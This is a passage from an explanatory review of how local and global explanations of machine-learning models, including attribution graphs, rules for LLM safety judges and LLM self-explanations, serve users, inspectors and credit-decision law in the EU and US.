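The evidence that local explanations teach people to predict unexplained inputs is much weaker. In the house-price experiment, the local group did better than the global group when the explanations were hidden, but this may have been due to the feedback. The students who saw anchors predicted new cases accurately, but they left many unanswered. Global explanations have no reliable advantage on new inputs either. They didn't help with the zebra images, and the tree rules worked well on screen but helped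 much less once people had to remember them.

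## Explaining single prompts and whole language models

The input to a language model is a prompt, a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and most real prompts are longer. Any collection of prompts covers a negligible fraction of the possible inputs.

The minimum number of explanations depends on how large a region each one covers, and researchers have no agreed way to draw such regions for prompts. Two houses are similar if they have similar sizes, ages and grades, but prompts are harder to compare. Changing one word in a prompt can reverse the answer, while a question and its French translation may share no words and get the same answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so an explanation may fail even at the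 input it describes.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that explain single answers with attribution graphs. Each graph shows how a model gets from the tokens in a prompt to the next token. It links the prompt to that next token through internal features, which are patterns of activity in the network that often correspond to a recognizable concept. Each connection shows how much one item contributes to another.

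A standard example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The graph leads from "Dallas" to internal features for Texas, and from there, together with features for "capital", to the answer "Austin". The graph shows that the model works out the state as an intermediate step.

To build a graph, researchers first replace parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the result as a local replacement model, which is linear and has its attention frozen. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use a variant that works with individual neurons. They calculate

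contribution = activity of the neuron × change in the output per unit of activity

where the output is the sum of the model's scores for the five likeliest next tokens. They keep only neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of that sum.

An attribution graph holds for one prompt because the calculation treats every nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant measured on that prompt. A different prompt produces different constants. In this respect the graph resembles the linear formula for one on-off pattern of a ReLU network.

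Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a success rate for individual explanations, so it doesn't measure how many other prompts any of those graphs would describe.

Another approach is to read the weights between internal features directly, since these are the same for every prompt. But millions of features share the same channels, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Counting pairs more heavily when they are often active together removes many of these meaningless connections. However, the result then depends on the text sampled to measure how often this happens, and it leaves out influences that pass through attention.

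### Combining graphs from many prompts

A graph can contain hundreds of internal features, which researchers have usually sorted by hand into groups with similar roles. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do the sorting. In 97 of 100 prompts about state capitals, the model found a group for the intermediate step, the state. They then annotated 1,000 graphs for text from Wikipedia and had another model select the interesting ones for people to read. Each graph takes less work to produce this way, but the method still produces 1,000 separate graphs.

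Arora and colleagues group features across prompts instead. For each prompt, they measure how similarly two features respond to the input tokens (a) and how similarly they affect the output (b), counting negative values as zero. The similarity for that prompt is

2ab / (a + b)

which is high only if both numbers are high. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, it is 0.18, whereas a simple average would be 0.5. They average this figure over the prompts in which both features appear, then form the groups. A pair that appears together in one prompt can therefore count as just as similar as a pair that appears together in a hundred.

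The method rarely puts features with opposite effects in the same group. With 64 groups, it did so for 0.0% of pairs, compared with 10.3% for a standard clustering method. But the groups were not sharply separated, scoring 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. One language model then described each group, and another predicted the group's behaviour from the description. On average, these predictions had a correlation with the measured values of 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for predictions from descriptions written by people.

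Combining scores across prompts also requires deciding how to treat features that matter for only some of them. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses several phrasings of a request for the same fact and combines each feature's scores using two power means, which raise the scores to a power, average them and then reverse the power. A power of ½ favours features that recur, and a power of 2 favours features with one very high score.

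| Scores on four phrasings | Power ½ | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 2 |

The method discards any feature that changes in opposite directions on different phrasings. This avoids the cancellation that makes averaged SHAP values misleading, but it also removes the features needed to understand why the phrasing matters.

Graphs for related prompts share some parts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs for 100 prompts per concept, such as toxicity or sentiment. The features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, while the rest of the graph varied. These ratios do not establish that a small core explains most prompts, because the best features could appear in only 6% of the graphs and random ones in 1%. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) similarly divides a graph into a stable core and parts that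 vary when the prompt changes slightly.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, come closest to choosing a few explanations for many prompts. Their graphs show what makes a model's attention heads, the units that carry out attention, focus on particular tokens. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should continue with "Mary". They traced a separate graph for every prompt the model completed correctly and measured the distance between two graphs as

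1 − (connections in both graphs / connections in at least one)

They grouped similar graphs and represented each group by the graph with the smallest average distance to the others. For GPT-2, an early language model, two groups were enough, one for each order of the names. The graphs for Pythia, a model of similar size, fell into many smaller groups that followed the wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". So two prompts can be close together for one model but not for the other, and a distance based only on the text would not show this.

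Even two representative graphs are a lot to read, because the GPT-2 graphs for this task had 154 connections on average, or about 308 for two. Automatic descriptions passed a statistical test for only 63% of the connections in GPT-2, and for 31% in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model. All the prompts came from a few templates for one narrow task. Similar connections also do not guarantee that a representative graph would correctly predict the model's output for the other prompts in its group.

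### A global summary of a model that judges text

Some language models have narrower jobs, such as judging whether a prompt is harmful, which may be easier to summarize. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) present GloVE, a method that turns local explanations of such a judge into one set of rules.

1. A language model proposes concepts in favour of each possible verdict. One prompt, which the judge wrongly called harmful, asked how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking. The concepts included "cutting off heads" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
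2. LIME finds the words that most influenced the judge, here "cut off" on one side and "fish" and "cooking" on the other.
3. Another language model removes concepts that those words do not support. The rest form a local explanation, which states that the prompt is harmful because of some concepts despite others.
4. GloVE groups similar concepts from all the local explanations, and a language model suggests broader labels for each group.
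5. A program called FactReasoner estimates how probable it is that each concept implies a label. GloVE chooses the label that the most concepts imply and merges those concepts into it.
6. After repeating steps 4 and 5, GloVE turns the remaining concepts into rules.

The checks in steps 3 and 5 test whether the words fit the concepts and whether the concepts fit the labels, but neither removes a concept from a prompt to see whether the verdict changes. The guarantee for the labels also weakens with each round of merging. If the required probability is 0.9, the guaranteed factor after ten rounds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

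Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, which builds a decision tree from important words. They tested both on seven datasets, with Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard as judges. The table shows how often the rules agreed with the judge.

| Dataset | Granite: GloVE | Granite: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
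| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

GloVE was clearly better for Granite Guardian, but not for LlamaGuard. The highest scores are less impressive than they look, because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, and labelling every prompt harmful would probably score nearly as well. XSTest is harder because it includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and there GloVE agreed with the judges on only 74% and 60% of prompts. GELPE agreed with LlamaGuard on 63% of XSTest prompts, but its F1 score, which measures how well it identifies one class of prompts, was only 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE.

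Staying accurate when someone rewords the prompts can be a fault in rules meant to explain a judge, though Gajcin and colleagues count it as a strength. Adding unrelated text around the OpenAIMod prompts lowered the accuracy of one judge, Granite Guardian, by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the rules rose by four. A faithful explanation would have become less accurate along with the judge, so the rules don't reveal an important weakness.

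In a small study, 18 employees saw rules from one of the two methods and predicted the judge's verdict on ten XSTest prompts. Those with GloVE were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the methods was not significant. Participants found GloVE's rules more useful, but Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that people struggled to understand them. The rules also disagreed with the judges on XSTest so often that even participants who applied them perfectly would have made many wrong predictions.

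### Proofs that cover every input

For a very small model, an explanation can come with a guarantee that covers every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. But each additional number multiplies that count by 64, so ten numbers would give more than 10¹⁸ inputs.

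The models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Raising a number by 1 makes its attention about 3.4 times as large, so if the two largest numbers are 40 and 39, the 40 gets roughly three quarters of the attention and the model outputs 40.

Gross and colleagues used this account to prove how accurate the models are without testing every input.

| Method | Operations | Proven accuracy, on average |
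|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Test only simplified sequences | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the model | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Each simplified sequence contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The model's attention produces a weighted average, so for the input 3, 9, 40, 12, if the model is correct on all the versions that mix 40 and 12 with only 3 or only 9, it must also be correct when 3 and 9 are both present. The computation then grows with the cube of the number of possible values and the square of the sequence length, instead of exponentially.

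The shortest proofs don't even test all combinations of three numbers. They describe the main pattern of attention with a simple formula and assume that whatever the formula leaves out has the worst possible effect. The models are 99.92% accurate, but the proof can no longer establish this. One version with cruder estimates of the leftover errors proved only that the accuracy is at least 0.0003%.

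These figures measure coverage strictly, because a method counts an input as a failure unless it can show that the model answers it correctly. The 70.2% is therefore a lower limit on the share of all possible inputs that the models get right, including untested ones. Attribution graphs and GloVE's rules do not provide a comparable limit.

Extending this to a real language model would be difficult. With 50,000 tokens instead of 64 numbers, there are 125 trillion combinations of three. The transformers in the experiment also had only one layer and one attention head, and lacked the other processing steps of a full language model. Small unexplained errors in different parts of a network usually don't all add up in the worst way, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they do unless someone can explain why they don't. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a problem in practice. A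 proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for most questions people ask a chatbot.

### Whether a model's explanation predicts its other answers

Language models can also explain their own answers in words. Counterfactual simulation, the test with altered inputs, can show whether such an explanation also helps predict the answers to other prompts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from public datasets into prompts, such as a description of a patient who may have heart disease, and paired each with a real record that differed in at most two features. This gave 7,000 pairs. Five other language models predicted the answers to the altered prompts, with and without the explanation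 of the original answer. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which closes 35% of the gap to perfect prediction. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

Most of this gain remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's own explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The score for the GPT-5 family fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. One reason may be that any sensible explanation corrects a common mistake. Without explanations, the predicting models wrongly predicted a changed answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 12% to 20% with explanations.

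For 5% to 15% of the altered prompts, depending on the model, all five predictions were wrong despite the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the predictions might have been wrong anyway. In one example, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

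Random variation in the answers accounts for only part of the remaining error. Someone who always predicted the most likely answer of Qwen3-32B, an open model, would score 78%, but its explanations scored 36%.

People gained much less from explanations than the predicting models did. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. Adding background facts to the question produced the largest gain, six percentage points. On questions that GPT-3.5 had altered, accuracy fell by two points. A language model doing the same task agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so tests with language models are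 a poor guide to what people learn.

The type of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions, each about the same passage of text. Showing a predicting model the step-by-step reasoning behind the first answer raised its accuracy in predicting the second by 18 to 24 percentage points. A short justification written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points. Reasoning from Llama-3 added 24 points when predicting its own answers and an average of 18 when predicting those of other models, so much of the useful information was probably about the passage, such as whether it contained the requested fact. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the Qwen models: their explanations to the user helped more than their much longer reasoning. The difference may be because the prompts in that study required a judgment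 about a person rather than a search through a text.

An explanation also helps less as prompts get further from the one it explains. Mayne and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on prompts altered in up to one, three or five features, and the score fell each time they raised the limit. They could measure distance this way because every prompt came from a table, but ordinary prompts have no such measure.

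Even such a table would take many explanations to cover. Suppose the prompts describe people by ten features with four possible values each. An explanation that held for every change of up to two features would cover 436 of the 1,048,576 possible prompts, so covering them all would take at least 2,405. The explanations in the experiment were less reliable, correcting at most about a third of the predictors' errors on such changes.

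## What users, practitioners and the law ask explanations to do

A customer whose loan application is rejected usually wants to know why, and one accurate local explanation can answer that, no matter how many it would take to cover all applicants. The people who inspect the bank's model do need explanations that cover all applicants, because they want to know how the model decides in general.

### What designers hear from users

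Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 IBM designers and user-experience practitioners for *Questioning the AI*. Their products included tools for doctors and supply-chain managers. The interviewees went through cards with typical questions about an AI system, such as why it made a particular prediction or what its overall logic is, and said whether users asked those questions. If time allowed, they also ranked the cards.

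Questions about why the system gave a particular answer came up for every product and often ranked at the top. Users asked them mostly when an answer surprised them, and the explanation could determine what they did next. For example, if a tool predicts that weather will delay a delivery, the manager can do nothabout it, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem.

Interviewees also considered global explanations important, especially for people who check a system's quality or can change the model or its data. One company wanted to know which attributes mattered most so that it could ask the manufacturer to include them in the data. People with a background in AI or analytics were more likely to want global explanations.

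One interviewee could not imagine busy doctors interrupting their work to "read more about this AI", but thought the doctors would probably want some confirmation of how it makes decisions. Liao and colleagues treat this as a problem of finding the right level of detail.

Many of the global questions were narrow. Users asked which features mattered most, or whether the system used a certain feature at all. A "no" to the second question is a claim about every input, so a single local explanation cannot establish it.

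Local explanations did not always answer users' questions either. One interviewee complained that LIME could attribute a poor sales forecast for a pair of trousers to their boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would sell better.

These interviews are indirect evidence about users, because Liao and colleagues spoke only to designers, all at one company. The designers also worked mainly on tools for analysis and decision support, where people may want explanations more than elsewhere.

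### How legal experts judged explanations of a refused loan

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether explanations of a credit decision would satisfy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. In their scenario, a bank uses a random forest to predict each applicant's risk and rejects anyone whose score reaches 0.5. The experts acted as the bank's legal consultant, and the explanations were meant for an ordinary customer.

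State and colleagues contacted about thirty experts. They received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. Every expert judged a global SHAP plot, which averages SHAP values over many applicants, and two of three types of local explanation. They did this for two customers the model had classed as high-risk, one correctly and one by mistake.

| Explanation | Experts | What they found useful | What they found missing |
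|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Very little | The customer's own details, the training data, the score that counts as high-risk |
| Local SHAP: each feature's contribution for this customer | 8 | Shows the customer where to ask further questions | More about the individual features, and plain text instead of a plot |
| DiCE: similar applicants whom the model would accept | 6 | Lets customers check their data and see how to improve their chances | How the method chose the examples, changes a customer can actually make, a way to assess discrimination |
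| LORE: one rule for the refusal and one for an approval | 4 | Opinions ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the others | The effect of changes other than the suggested one, and natural language |

In direct comparisons, the experts preferred local explanations to the global one. One wrote that it did not seem possible to argue for a customer's creditworthiness from the global plot alone. A small majority thought DiCE would let a customer contest the decision, and the experts were evenly split on local SHAP. But State and colleagues could not name any method that clearly complied with the GDPR.

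Some of the experts did not think local explanations were enough. One wrote that, regardless of the outcome, "I need to know how the model works", and others suggested combining local and global explanations. The experts considered global SHAP, local SHAP and DiCE inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair, but disagreed about LORE.

A local explanation can be completely accurate and still not show whether a decision is fair. Suppose a bank tells a woman that it refused her loan because her income is below €2,000 a month. She cannot tell from this whether the bank lends to men with the same income, or whether the limit excludes far more women than men. To find out, someone has to compare her case with many others.

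With so few experts, the differences between the local methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. The preference for local explanations may also have depended on the format of the global one. An averaged SHAP plot can hide whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction and how features combine. The experts did not judge a global set of rules or a regional explanation, either of which might have been more useful to a customer.

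### A credit score behind a €10 phone contract

State and colleagues assumed that people need an explanation to exercise their right to contest an automated decision. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its introductory recitals, so lawyers long disagreed about whether the right existed. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert for the court in Vienna thought the company should also disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which that value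 stayed the same.

According to the Court of Justice, the company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The main purpose is to let her express her view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but the company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The court in Vienna could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release, adds that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

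The customer has a right to learn how the mechanism works, which requires a global explanation, and how it produced her result, which requires a local one. But the global explanation only has to be detailed enough for her to understand and contest her own case.

A complete formula is an exact global explanation, but sending it to the customer would not satisfy the court if it were too complex to follow. A local statement such as "with two more years at your current address, you would have passed" might be enough, although it leaves out most of the model. To verify that statement, the company only has to run the model once on the changed data.

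The customer cannot run the model herself, so the expert in Vienna wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers. The list would contain other people's results, and checking explanations from outside can take a lot of data. If a company objects that information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

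### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output. The system's use must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

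Under Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), the organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. The main elements call for a local account. The system's role concerns procedure, such as whether a loan officer could overrule the score, so explaining it does not require a global account of the model. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

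The right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Those rules are in Chapter III. The postponement does not cover Chapter IX, which contains the right to an explanation (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

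It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system has that status before December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts the operators of high-risk systems already in use by then, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption could also free a lender with an older scoring system from Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

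Another provision of the AI Act comes closer to requiring a global explanation. Providers of high-risk systems must inform the organisations that use them, such as banks, about the systems' capabilities and limitations. The duty does not extend to those organisations' customers, and it is among the postponed rules.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires only a local explanation when a lender refuses credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards is not enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against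 the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

The commentary describes two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Under either method, the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. The two methods can rank the reasons differently.

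| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 12 | 35 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 10 | 32 | 17 |

The applicant's main weakness is income when compared with people who just passed, and credit history when compared with all applicants. If the score is a sum of points and the factors are independent, each factor's shortfall in points from the average of all applicants is its SHAP value with the sign reversed. Either reason can be correct for this applicant, but neither shows how many points the applicant would gain from a higher income or a longer credit history.

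### Contesting a decision and inspecting a model

A person who contests one decision needs an explanation that is accurate for their own data and for any changes they might propose. An inspector or developer cannot reliably infer how the whole model behaves from a handful of such explanations. If each explanation holds for 1% of applicants, ten of them cover at most 10%. The inspector may still feel well informed, as people often did after seeing a few SHAP explanations.

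The explanations that reach an inspector may also be a skewed sample. US lenders give reasons only to people they refuse. Even if most refusal notices mention low income, the inspector does not know how many applicants with the same income got loans. Comparing approval rates would show this, and regional explanations with clear boundaries would give a better overview of the model.

However, a few local explanations can be enough to reveal a fault. To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using pictures in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same predictions with LIME explanations that highlighted the snow.

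| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ten explanations worked well here because the fault affected many of the pictures. If a fault shows up in a share q of all local explanations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random ones is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If someone reads explanations for ten randomly chosen cases, the chance of seeing a fault at least once is 97% when it shows up in 30% of cases, but only 10% when it shows up in 1%. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound. Even a fault in a quarter of cases would not appear in any of the ten explanations about 6% of the time.

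A suspected fault still needs a direct test, because the explanation may be wrong. For the wolf classifier, a developer could remove the snow from a picture and see whether the prediction changes.

The Austrian customer's own case was enough to show that something was wrong, because a very good credit standing did not fit with the refusal of a €10 contract. An inspector could look for faults more efficiently by starting with complaints like hers, but could not use those complaints to estimate how common the faults are.
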